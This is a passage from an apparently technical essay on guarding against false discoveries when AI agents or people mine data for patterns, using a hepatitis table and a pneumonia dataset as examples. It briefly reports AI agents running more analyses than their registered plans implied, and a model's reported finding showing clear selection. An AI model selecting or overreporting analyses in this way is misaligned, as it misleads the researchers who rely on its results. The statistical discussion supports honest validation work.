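The method suits large tables, but a tenth of the hepatitis table, the fraction used in those simulations, would contain only about 15 patients and three deaths. A permutation test is more practical here. The agent would repeat its whole search on each shuffled table, and at $1.68 a run, 99 shuffles would cost about $166. The test requires that the agent not recognise the table, but it may recognise this one, which has been public since 1988.

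Another approach controls error while the tests are still running. "Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications" (Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which AI agents derive measurable predictions from a hypothesis and test them one after another. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula that Madras and colleagues used, $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, and multiplies the e-values together. With $\kappa = 0.5$, p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04 become 2.5, 5 and 2.5, and their product is about 31. At the 5% level, the system accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 20. A p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, which lowers the product.

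Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings from one fair bet on the next, so the 5% limit on false positives holds even if the agents don't decide in advance how many tests to run. The limit holds only if each p-value is valid given everything the agents have already learned, and each predicted effect is absent when the hypothesis is false. Agents that had already searched the same 155 patients' data for ideas would violate the first condition.

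### Logs, multiverse analysis and preregistration

*An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) considers stricter significance levels, preregistration, sensitivity analyses, and abandoning this style of testing. A stricter level is hard to choose when nobody knows how many analysis paths there were.

The easiest remedy is to log every analysis. Agents can record each model they fit and why, which human researchers rarely do. Readers of the log can see which tests an analyst ran, and so whether a reported rule was the best of many, but they can't see which tests she would have run on other data.

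In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every defensible analysis and reports all the results. The hepatitis analyst would run all 243 analyses and show how the result varies. Readers would see that the association for liver size changes direction depending on how missing values are handled. In "Specification Curve Analysis" (2020), Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson add a significance test, in which the analyst shuffles the data, reruns every analysis, and checks how often the shuffled data give results as strong overall as the real ones. The test covers all the listed analyses together, so it doesn't matter which one the analyst would have chosen.

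Miao and colleagues automate the idea by having agents with different opinions generate the analyses. On the immigration question, 4,392 models passed review, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average model's confidence interval, so the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error. Miao and colleagues also propose an "m-value", roughly the share of these models with a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

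A result can look ordinary and still have been selected, though. GPT-6-Luna's welfare finding had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, but the replays showed clear selection. Any multiverse also depends on who decides which analyses are reasonable. Adding many poor analyses can make a real pattern look fragile, and a flaw shared by every analysis will make a false pattern look robust.

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the data. It guards against both unintended forking paths and deliberate searches, such as those that led to 18 retractions for the food researcher Brian Wansink and his colleagues. It works only if someone compares the paper with the plan. Alizadeh and colleagues found that human teams ran 1.8 times as many models as their registered designs implied, and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many.

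The main objection to a fixed plan is that it hampers exploration. Gelman and Loken share this concern and say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. They suggest exploring freely and then preregistering a replication with new data, so that the plan restricts only the confirmation. They cite Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl, who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perception but repeated the study before publishing. The new sample was big enough to detect the original effect more than 99% of the time, yet the p-value was 0.59. Gelman and Loken concede that such replication is rarely possible for subjects such as wars and financial crises, where researchers can't collect more data at will.

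A plan registered today for the hepatitis table would prove little, because the analyst could already have examined the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the same problem in studies that use language models, where a researcher can run a released model repeatedly before registering a plan. The paper proposes registering the analysis for the next model instead. For the malaise rule, this would mean registering its exact conditions, exclusions and test before anyone knows the outcomes of a new group of patients.

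## Testing a pattern that the data suggested

Even without new patients or a count of the candidate patterns, an analyst can separate the evidence that suggested a pattern from the evidence that tests it. Statisticians call using the same evidence for both "double dipping". Breiman called this practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992 (quoted in Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026, *Inference conditional on selection*).

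### How far the same rows mislead

Suppose someone adds 100 columns of random yes-or-no values to the hepatitis table, each dividing the 155 patients into two groups of about the same size. The columns are unrelated to survival, but survival rates will still differ by chance between the two groups in each column, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The column with the widest gap will typically show a difference of about 17 points, such as 88% survival in one group and 71% in the other, with a p-value of about 0.007. If the analyst tests that column on the same 155 patients used to choose it, the p-value will be below 0.05 in 99.4% of such tables. On 155 new patients, it would be below 0.05 only 5% of the time, and the average gap would be zero.

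Confidence intervals fail in the same way. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets with no signal, picked the candidate with the highest value in each, and calculated an ordinary 90% interval for it. The interval contained the true value in only 0.85% of the datasets. When the signal was strong, it did so in 88.8%, because the best candidate stood out enough that chance hardly affected the choice. Double dipping is therefore most misleading when the pattern is weak.

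Fitting a new model to the chosen features doesn't test them if the same rows were used to choose them. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman generated 100 rows of random noise, with 50 feature columns and an outcome. In a regression on all 50 columns, one was significant at the 5% level. He kept the 15 columns with p-values below 0.25 and ran the regression again on the same rows. Six of the 15 were then significant at the 5% level, and the model as a whole had a p-value of 0.0005.

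Another common check compares a subgroup with an equally large random set of patients. Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen argue in *Expect the Unexpected* that this check is too weak, because a search through many possible subgroups is likely to find some that differ from random sets.

### Splitting the table

The simplest remedy is to search one part of the table and test on the other.

1. Divide the patients at random before anyone looks at the outcomes, with the same share of deaths in each part, and lock one part away.
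2. Search the other part in any way at all. Nobody needs to count or log the attempts.
3. Write down a short list of patterns, with the exact conditions, the direction of each effect and the test.
4. Test only those patterns on the locked part, and correct for the length of the list.
5. Report every pattern on the list, including the ones that failed.

The correction in step 4 is much milder than a correction for the full search. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.00015 for 338 candidate rules, but only 0.01 for the five rules on the list. The difference grows with the size of the search. In *Discovering Significant Patterns*, Webb (2007) searched random tables for rules with up to four conditions, of which there were 12.3 billion. Correcting for all of them meant a threshold of about 4 in a trillion, while correcting for 1,000 rules chosen using half the rows meant 0.00005. Neither approach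 accepted any rules from the random tables.

Splitting the data leaves fewer rows in each half. Webb compared splitting with correcting for the full search on tables with 40 true rules and between 250 and 16,000 rows. The correction found more of the true rules in small tables, and splitting found more in large ones. On ten real tables, the smallest with 3,177 rows, splitting found the most rules in seven and the full correction in three. Splitting worked best when Webb listed a rule for testing in the second half only if it had passed an uncorrected significance test in the first, since this kept the list short.

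Liu, Zhang and Wong got a less favourable result for splitting in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*. They planted one rule in tables of 2,000 rows. The rule covered 400 rows and had a confidence of 60%, against a base rate of 50%. A permutation test found it in almost every table, Bonferroni correction found it in 44 of 100, and splitting found it least often. By a normal approximation, such a rule typically has a p-value of about 0.000008 in the whole table and 0.0016 in half of it, which is about 200 times larger. When the planted rule had a confidence of 70%, all three methods found it every time.

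### What half of the hepatitis table can confirm

Half of the hepatitis table has about 78 patients, of whom 16 died. Suppose a feature divides them evenly, and that in the population 12% of patients with the feature die and 29% of those without it. This is a moderate effect, with the odds of death about three times as high in patients without the feature. The best of 100 noise columns typically shows the same gap. The table below gives the chance that a one-sided Fisher's exact test confirms the feature's effect.

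| Test | Threshold | Chance of confirming the effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 155 patients, one pattern named in advance | 0.05 | 81% |
| Half of the patients, one pattern on the list | 0.05 | 48% |
| Half of the patients, five patterns on the list | 0.01 | 25% |
| All 155 patients, corrected for 338 patterns | 0.00015 | 10% |

With 39 patients in each group, we would expect about five deaths in the low-risk group and 11 in the other. The pattern passes at the 1% level only if the low-risk group has at most three deaths.

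The 25% chance of confirming the pattern also assumes that it got onto the list. To be among the best five of 338 mostly useless candidates, it would need a p-value of roughly 0.015 (5/338) or lower in the first half, which has a 25% to 48% chance of happening. The overall chance of finding and confirming the effect is then about 6% to 12%, no better than correcting for the full search. For 80% power with five patterns on the list, the second half would need about 250 patients and 50 deaths, so the whole table would need about 500 patients.

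A very strong pattern can still be statistically significant after the data is split in half. If each half had 10 of the 20 patients with the rarer ascites value and 7 of their 14 deaths, the p-value in each half would be about 0.0004.

A random split may not divide them evenly, however, and Hämäläinen and Webb warn that the results can depend on which rows land in each part. An analyst who tries several splits and reports the best one is searching again. Nicolai Meinshausen, Lukas Meier and Peter Bühlmann proposed a valid way to use many splits in "p-Values for High-Dimensional Regression" (2009). The analyst repeats the whole procedure on, say, 100 random splits, gives a pattern a p-value of 1 in any split where it doesn't make the list, and reports twice the median of its corrected p-values. This makes the result depend less on any one split, but the median for the moderate effect above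 would nearly always be 1.

Splitting also comes too late for the malaise and anorexia rule, since all 155 patients have already helped to suggest it.

### Selective inference

Selective inference uses all the rows to search for a pattern and then adjusts the test to account for the search. William Fithian, Dennis Sun and Jonathan Taylor state the requirement in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014): "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." A selective p-value compares the result only with the chance results that would have led to the same choice of pattern, whereas an ordinary p-value compares it with everything chance could have produced.

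The simplest case is a contest among independent candidates. Express each candidate's result as a z-score, the number of standard errors above zero. Let $z_1$ be the winner's score and $z_2$ the runner-up's. The winner had to score above $z_2$ to be chosen at all, so the test asks how surprising $z_1$ is among scores above $z_2$:

$$p = \frac{1-\Phi(z_1)}{1-\Phi(z_2)}$$

Here $1-\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. For a winner with a score of 3, the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.00135.

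| Runner-up's score | Selective p-value |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 | 0.06 |
| 2.9 | 0.72 |

With 100 candidates, a Bonferroni correction would give an adjusted p-value of 0.135 in all three cases. The selective test is more powerful than Bonferroni when one candidate is much stronger than the rest, but it is almost useless when the second-best is nearly as strong. Such near-ties are common among extracted rules because many of them describe nearly the same patients.

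For more complicated searches, someone has to work out mathematically which datasets would have led to the same choice. Jason Lee and colleagues did this in 2016 for features that the lasso selects, and others have done it for regression trees and some kinds of clustering. The search must follow a fixed algorithm, so the method can't correct for choosing a pattern by looking at plots. The confidence intervals can also be extremely wide when the choice was close. Danijel Kivaranovic and Hannes Leeb proved in 2021 that the average width of these intervals can be infinite for the lasso.

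#### Whether to condition on the choice

Neufeld and colleagues argue for conditioning because Bonferroni intervals can miss the true effect too often when the search has picked the wrong pattern. In their simulation, one candidate had a real effect of 4 standard errors and the others had none. Bonferroni's 90% intervals contained the true effect 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the search picked a candidate with no effect. An analyst who picked the wrong treatment would also be too confident about how well it works.

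Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari, however, argue in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) that for every conditional method there is an unconditional one that rejects at least the same null hypotheses, and possibly more. An analyst who wants to limit false positives over the whole search gains nothing by conditioning. Conditioning makes more sense when someone will act on a single selected pattern and needs an estimate of its size that accounts for the selection.

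#### Holding back some information

Some methods use part of the information in the data to search for a pattern and all of it to test that pattern. In data carving, the analyst searches half of the rows, then tests on all the rows while conditioning on the choice made from the first half. Fithian and colleagues proved that this is more powerful than testing on the second half alone. Another approach adds a little random noise to the search, so that choosing between patterns with close scores no longer uses up nearly all the information.

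Neufeld and colleagues compared several methods on simulated tables with 200 rows and 20 features. Each method used a small regression tree to divide the rows into four groups, then estimated the average outcome in each group. All the methods that accounted for selection reached the target 90% coverage. Splitting the data into training and test rows sometimes left a group with no test rows, which made its interval infinite. Full selective inference found the groups most accurately but gave very wide intervals when the effects were weak. The version with added noise gave narrower intervals than data splitting for groups of the same quality. It requires a continuous outcome with normally distributed errors of known variance, so it doesn't apply directly to outcomes such as survival or death.

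### Data thinning

Data thinning splits each measurement rather than the set of patients. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) introduced it as a general method, and *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) showed that ordinary sample splitting is a special case.

Counts are the easiest example. Suppose a laboratory counts 40 cells of some type in a patient's sample. The analyst tosses a coin for each cell to decide whether to count it in the search table or the test table, which might put 22 in one and 18 in the other. Every patient appears in both tables, and the two new counts are independent if the original counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random events.

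For a normally distributed measurement $Y$ with known variance $\sigma^2$, the analyst chooses a share $\epsilon$ of the information for the search and draws random noise $\zeta$ with variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2$. The two parts are

$$Y_{\text{search}} = \epsilon Y + \zeta \qquad Y_{\text{test}} = (1-\epsilon)Y - \zeta$$

Both parts contain $Y$, which contributes $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2$ to their covariance. The noise enters them with opposite signs and contributes the negative of that amount, so the covariance is zero and the parts are independent.

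Thinning doesn't work for survival in the hepatitis table, because a yes-or-no value can't be split into independent parts that each carry information. A related method, data fission, can split such values by allowing the parts to depend on each other, but the analysis becomes difficult and standard software doesn't cover it. An analyst could thin albumin if it were the outcome, but a wrong value for $\sigma^2$ would leave the two parts correlated and bring back some of the double dipping.

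Neufeld and colleagues clustered 1,000 blood cells of a single type into two groups and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the groups, though few real differences should exist. Thinning gave better p-values than double dipping, but they were still too small, probably because the counts didn't quite follow the assumed distributions. In a second dataset with two real cell types, 800 of 1,000 genes were significant at the 1% level with double dipping, compared with 644 to 714 with thinning, fission and selective inference. *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) extends thinning to models chosen by the lasso and similar methods.

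### The reusable holdout

Locked rows no longer provide an independent test of a pattern once an analyst has seen how it performed on them and revised it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, a program designed to let an analyst consult the same locked rows many times. The analyst has access to those rows only through the program.

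1. The analyst explores the training rows freely and submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program compares its average on the training rows with its average on the locked rows.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, the program reports only that they agree.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the average from the locked rows with noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget.

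(Dwork and colleagues' introduction has the noisy average coming from the training rows. This looks like a slip, because the analyst already knows that average.)

The method borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person. If the answers barely depend on any single row, an analyst can't use them to build a pattern that fits the data by chance.

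Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on simulated data with 10,000 training rows, 10,000 locked rows and 10,000 useless features. Without Thresholdout, an analyst who used the locked rows to help choose features got a classifier that appeared to be more than 60% accurate on them, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this with a threshold of four percentage points, which is eight standard errors for an accuracy measured on 10,000 rows. For 78 rows, eight standard errors would be about 45 points, so the program would miss all but the most extreme overfitting, and it is better to open the locked half only once.

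### Knockoffs

Knockoffs test which features matter by comparing each one with a fake version of it. Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced the method in 2015. Candès, Yingying Fan and colleagues extended it to any kind of model in "Panning for Gold" (2018) and called their version model-X knockoffs.

1. Build a fake copy of every feature without using the outcomes. The copies must relate to one another and to the other features just as the originals do, so that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
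2. Train a model on the originals and the copies together. It can be a lasso, a random forest or a neural network.
3. For each feature $j$, subtract the copy's importance from the original's and call the result $W_j$. If the feature tells us nothing about the outcome beyond what the other features do, the original and the copy are equally likely to win.
4. Choose a target $q$ for the false discovery rate and find the lowest threshold $T$ that satisfies

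$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -T\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge T\}} \le q$$

5. Report the features with $W_j \ge T$.

The number of copies that win by a wide margin is an estimate of how many useless originals did the same. If 12 originals win by at least $T$ and no copy does, the ratio is (0 + 1)/12, or 8.3%, which meets a 10% target. If one copy does, the ratio is (1 + 1)/12, or 16.7%, and the threshold has to rise. The method needs no p-values, and its guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though it will then find fewer real features.

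The 1 in the numerator makes knockoffs unsuitable for tables with few columns. The hepatitis table has 19 features, so the ratio is always at least 1/19, or 5.3%. With a 5% target, the method can't report any features, even if all 19 matter. With a 10% target, it must report at least ten features or none.

#### What the copies require

The analyst needs to know the joint distribution of the features to build the copies, but not how the features relate to the outcome. Geneticists have detailed models of how neighbouring variants are inherited together, which help them meet this requirement. Candès and colleagues applied knockoffs to genetic data on Crohn's disease from about 5,000 people and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

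The analyst has to estimate the distribution from the same small table. Only 80 hepatitis patients have complete records. Thirteen of the 19 features have just two values, and these 13 alone allow 8,192 combinations. Even if all 19 features were normally distributed, the analyst would have to estimate 19 averages and 190 variances and covariances. Barber, Candès and Richard Samworth showed in 2020 that errors in the estimated distribution can raise the false discovery rate, by an amount that depends on the size of the errors. A table of unlabelled cases, such as other patients with the same features measured but no recorded outcome, would help a lot in estimating the distribution.

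Correlated features cause a different problem. If malaise and anorexia nearly always occur together, a valid copy of anorexia must correlate with malaise almost as strongly as the original does. The copy therefore closely resembles the original, and the two score about the same. The copies are also random, so a second run may report different features. Analysts have to fix the random seed in advance or combine many runs.

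### Significance tests for what a black-box model relies on

SHAP values and permutation importance rank features but don't show whether a score could have arisen by chance. Allen and colleagues consider such interpretations much harder to validate than predictions. An analyst can compare a prediction with a recorded outcome, but the data don't include a feature's true importance. The tests below instead check scores against a null hypothesis.

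**Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO)** measures how much worse a model predicts without a feature. Jing Lei and colleagues described it in "Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression" (2018).

1. Split the rows. On one half, train a model $\hat f$ with all the features and another, $\hat f_{-j}$, without feature $j$.
2. For each row $i$ in the other half, calculate how much the error grows without the feature:

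$$\Delta_i = |Y_i - \hat f_{-j}(X_i)| - |Y_i - \hat f(X_i)|$$

3. Test whether the median of these differences is above zero, for example by counting how many are positive.

The test works for any model and needs no assumptions about how the features are distributed. Its result applies to the two trained models, though, and a model trained on 78 patients may not be accurate enough to use a feature that does matter. Like any method that retrains without one column, it also misses features that others can replace, so even ascites might well fail the test.

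**Conditional permutation** tests whether a feature is associated with the outcome once the other features are known. Unlike ordinary permutation importance, it exchanges values only between patients who are otherwise alike. To test whether anorexia helps predict survival once malaise is known, the analyst shuffles the anorexia column separately among patients with malaise and among those without it. This keeps the link between malaise and survival intact. The analyst then calculates the p-value as in any other permutation test.

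The conditional randomisation test in "Panning for Gold" extends this to many features at once by drawing new values for one column from its estimated distribution given the others. Unlike knockoffs, it produces a p-value for each feature and uses all the rows, so it can test a single feature chosen in advance. The analyst still has to model how that feature relates to the others. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that a test needs some assumption of this kind when the other features are continuous. A test that kept false positives to 5% under every distribution would detect any given real effect at most 5% of the time.

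With few rows, there can also be almost nothing to shuffle. Only one patient with malaise lacks anorexia, so shuffling within that group gives the same p-value, 0.097, as Fisher's exact test did for the anorexia condition. Any real evidence about anorexia would have to come from the 62 patients without malaise.

#### Interactions

Two features interact when their combined effect differs from what would be expected from their separate effects. A rule with two conditions, such as malaise and anorexia, doesn't establish that they interact.

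Interactions are much harder to confirm than single features. Suppose two features divide the 155 patients into four equal groups. The gap in survival for one feature has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. An interaction is the difference between two such gaps, each estimated from half of the patients, so its standard error is 13 points. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power only if the gaps differ by at least about 36 points, or about 51 if the test uses only half of the table. Searching through many pairs also requires a correction for multiple testing.

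Winston Chen, Yifan Jiang, William Noble and Yang Lu adapted knockoffs to this problem in "Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models" (2025). Their method, Diamond, trains a model on the features and their copies, scores every pair, and uses the pairs that include a copy to estimate how many high scores are due to chance. The usual interaction scores also respond to the features' separate effects, so two strong features can score highly as a pair without interacting. Diamond removes the separate effects from the scores before making the estimate, because copies have no separate effect on the outcome and the pairs that include them would otherwise be an unfair comparison. Diamond still needs good copies, so it has the same difficulty with small tables as other knockoff methods.

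### Choosing a method

The right test depends on the kind of pattern and on how much data the analyst can spare. The boundaries below are rough and apply when the outcome is about as common as death in the hepatitis table.

| Pattern | About 150 rows | About 500 to 5,000 rows | More than 5,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from a search that can be listed in full | Permutation correction on all rows | Permutation correction, or a split if the search is very large | Split with a short list |
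| Pattern from free exploration | New cases | Split made before exploring | Split, or a reusable holdout if many rounds are needed |
| Importance of a few named features | Conditional permutation | Conditional permutation or LOCO | LOCO |
| Choice among dozens of features or more | Treat as hypotheses | Knockoffs, if other data show how the features are related | Knockoffs |
| Interaction | Test only a pair named in advance | Short list on locked rows | Error-controlled search such as Diamond |
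| Average of a measured outcome in a subgroup | Selective inference with added noise, or thinning | The same, or a split | Split |

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of cases with the rarer value matters more than the number of rows. A dataset of 2,000 patients with 30 deaths belongs in the first column, because half of it would contain only 15 deaths.

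## Confounding, selection and recording errors

A pattern that passes a test on locked rows is probably real in the population the rows came from, but it may still mislead anyone who acts on it. Significance tests and held-out data guard against chance, but an association can also arise from how doctors treat patients, how patients got into the table or how someone labelled a column. A larger table from the same source will still contain such an association.

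### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One of the project's datasets had 14,199 patients and 46 features, and 1,542 patients (10.9%) died. Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared the methods in a 1997 paper. Neural networks were the most accurate. On another of the project's datasets, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

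*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem found through a less accurate program that produced readable rules. The program had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern in the data was real. The paper explains that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below the average. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Both explanations are plausible, but none of the 46 features records intensive care or how long a patient waited, so the data can't confirm either.

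The researchers noticed the rule because they could read it and it contradicted what doctors know about asthma. They concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have corrected that pattern, for example by removing the asthma column, but they could not know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, a network might recommend sending them home. The project chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

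Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model on the 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression. The model found the asthma pattern again, and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says the old neural networks had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule program had produced no rules about them. Extracted rules can therefore expose a bad pattern, but they can't show that there are no others.

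Intensive care comes between asthma and survival and doesn't cause asthma, so strictly speaking this isn't confounding. In hospitals that treat asthma this way, having asthma may really lower a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. But the risk can't be expected to stay low if a hospital uses the model to withhold the care that lowered it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the model good for health insurers, who only need to know how many patients will die under existing care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions.

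The repairs also have weaknesses. A model retrained without the asthma column might assign some of the effect to wheezing, which is another of the 46 features. Changing the weight by hand avoids this, but the new weight comes from a doctor's judgement rather than the data.

### A reversal that more rows do not remove

Strong confounding can reverse an association, which is called Simpson's paradox. The table below shows invented counts for 200 patients, half of whom received a new treatment.

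| | New treatment | No new treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men who recovered | 56 of 80 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Women who recovered | 6 of 20 (30%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| All who recovered | 62 of 100 (62%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

Treated patients recovered more often overall, by 19 percentage points, but less often than untreated patients of the same sex. The treatment looks better overall because most of the treated patients were men, and men recovered more often with or without it. If sex is the only confounder, the fair comparison weights the recovery rates for men and women by their shares of all patients. Half of all patients are men, so the recovery rates become (70% + 30%)/2 = 50% with the treatment and (75% + 35%)/2 = 55% without it.

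A larger sample makes a confounded estimate look more certain without correcting it. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 5 to 33 points with 200 patients, and from about 18 to 20 with 20,000 patients in the same proportions. Both intervals exclude −5, the difference after adjusting for sex.

Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *Specious rules*, turn this into a test for extracted rules. Let $Q$ be the condition of a rule (here, receiving the treatment), $C$ its outcome (recovery) and $X$ another variable (being male). They define the conditional leverage among men as

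$$\delta_c(Q, C \mid X) = P(X, Q, C) - P(X, Q)\,P(C \mid X)$$

For men, the value is the share of all patients who are men, were treated and recovered, minus the share expected if treatment and recovery were unrelated among men. The value for women is calculated the same way. A rule that looks positive overall is specious if neither value is above zero in the population.

In the example, both conditional values are −0.004, so the rule "treated, therefore recovers" is specious. Its overall leverage of 0.0475 is the sum of 0.0555 from differences between men and women and −0.008 from the two conditional values. The strongest associations in the table are between being male and treatment, and between being male and recovery. Hämäläinen and Webb say the same of the classic version of this example.

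In a real sample, chance could push both conditional values slightly above zero even if the rule is specious. Hämäläinen and Webb therefore recommend Birch's exact test, which extends Fisher's test to several groups. It gives the probability of seeing at least as many treated recoveries as the table contains if treatment and recovery were unrelated within each sex. They drop a rule when this probability is high, for instance above 0.05. Here it is about 0.8, although an ordinary test on all 200 patients gives a p-value below 0.01. When one rule adds a condition to another, Birch's test gives the same result as Webb's test of whether that condition helps. At the 0.05 threshold, the rule "malaise and anorexia, therefore survives" is specious once malaise is known, because the anorexia condition had a p-value of 0.097.

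The test is limited as a guide to causes. It can only check variables in the table, and Hämäläinen and Webb acknowledge that the confounder may not be among them. It also can't show whether the groups should be separated. Suppose the rows labelled "men" and "women" were instead "blood pressure fell" and "blood pressure did not fall", measured after treatment began. If patients had received the treatment at random, the overall gain of 19 points would be the correct estimate of its effect. Because the treatment lowers blood pressure in many patients, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure result would hide that benefit. The counts are the same in both cases, so we can't determine from them alone which comparison is right.

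### How selection creates associations

Two variables can be unrelated in the population but strongly associated in a dataset because of how people were selected for it. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 200 have malaise and 200 have an abnormal liver test. The two are unrelated, so 40 people have both. A clinic that accepts everyone with at least one of them has 360 patients. Of the 200 patients with malaise, 40 (20%) have an abnormal test. All 160 patients without malaise have an abnormal test, because the clinic would not have accepted them otherwise.

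A rule miner given the clinic's records would find "no malaise, therefore abnormal liver test" with a confidence of 100%. The rule would also hold for new patients at that clinic and at any other clinic with the same admission policy. Admission is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Restricting the data to one value of a collider, or adjusting for it in a model, can create an association between its causes.

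An analyst can introduce selection by deleting incomplete rows. The documentation of the R package ESKNN describes a version of the hepatitis table that keeps only the 80 patients with no missing values. Thirteen of them died (16%), so 19 of the 75 discarded patients must have died (25%). The difference may be due to chance, but deleting those rows raises the base rate of survival to 84%, above TabProbe's 80% threshold. If doctors kept fuller records for patients on antivirals and for patients who lived, a complete record would also be a collider, and keeping only complete rows could distort the association between antivirals and survival.

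Babies whose mothers smoked are more likely to die in infancy than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die. Sonia Hernández-Díaz, Enrique Schisterman and Miguel Hernán offered an explanation in "The Birth Weight 'Paradox' Uncovered?" (2006). Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do more dangerous problems such as birth defects. If a small baby's mother didn't smoke, one of those other causes is more likely. An analyst who adjusts for birth weight might therefore conclude that smoking protects small babies.

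### Why a predictive model adjusts for too much

A predictive model usually uses every available feature, because each one may improve its predictions. Reading the model causally means treating each feature's effect as adjusted for all the other features. This adjustment removes some confounding, but it can also include colliders and the steps through which a cause works.

Suppose an antiviral drug prevents deaths only by reducing liver damage, and bilirubin measures this damage perfectly. If a model already uses a patient's bilirubin to predict death, adding the drug column won't improve its predictions. The best possible model could therefore leave that column out, even though the drug saves lives.

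The right adjustments also differ between features. Estimating the effect of bilirubin may require adjusting for the drug, but estimating the full effect of the drug requires not adjusting for bilirubin. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland (2013) used the term "the Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in one regression as the causal effect of its variable. Readers can make the same mistake with an extracted list of 19 feature importances.

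SHAP values have the same problem because they describe the model's predictions. In the drug example, the drug's marginal SHAP value would be zero for every patient. Yellow skin, which high bilirubin causes, could have a large SHAP value in a model without bilirubin, although changing the colour of a patient's skin would not help the liver. In a model that adds up one term per feature, the marginal SHAP value of asthma is the asthma term minus its average. A SHAP plot of such a pneumonia model would correctly show that asthma lowers the prediction. Marginal SHAP replaces one input and leaves the others alone, as an experiment might, but it measures how the model's prediction changes, not what would happen to the patient.

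Changing the explanation method doesn't solve this. Rawal and colleagues say that SHAP can suggest incorrect hypotheses, and that their own Rule of Thumb method makes no causal assumptions. But learning that a pneumonia patient has asthma should lower one's estimate of the model's predicted risk, so their method would very likely report the asthma pattern too. Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed "Causal Shapley Values" (2020), which estimate the results of changing a feature, but the analyst has to supply assumptions about which features cause which others.

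Caruana and colleagues argue for readable models but warn that readability makes it tempting to interpret a model causally. In their pneumonia model, the predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. They suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They also say that such details could come from overfitting or from correlation with unmeasured variables.

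### What "yes" means in the hepatitis table

Labels can also be wrong, and if a label is wrong in every row, no statistical test of an association will detect the error. The pneumonia data contain a mild example. The heart rate is recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, which means that nobody measured it or the doctor assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A program that treated the zeros as measurements would extract the rule that patients with no heartbeat tend to survive pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues discovered this coding only because the curve for heart rate had an odd shape.

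The hepatitis table has a more serious problem. The raw file codes each symptom as 1 or 2, and its documentation doesn't clearly state which number means "yes". The UCI archive's page lists the values of each symptom as "no, yes", which suggests that 1 is no and 2 is yes. Data Science Dojo, a training company that hosts a copy, explicitly states this coding. The ESKNN documentation gives the opposite, 1 for yes and 2 for no.

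Karabulut and colleagues must have read code 2 for malaise as "yes", because only the patients with that code survived often enough to fit a rule that predicts survival.

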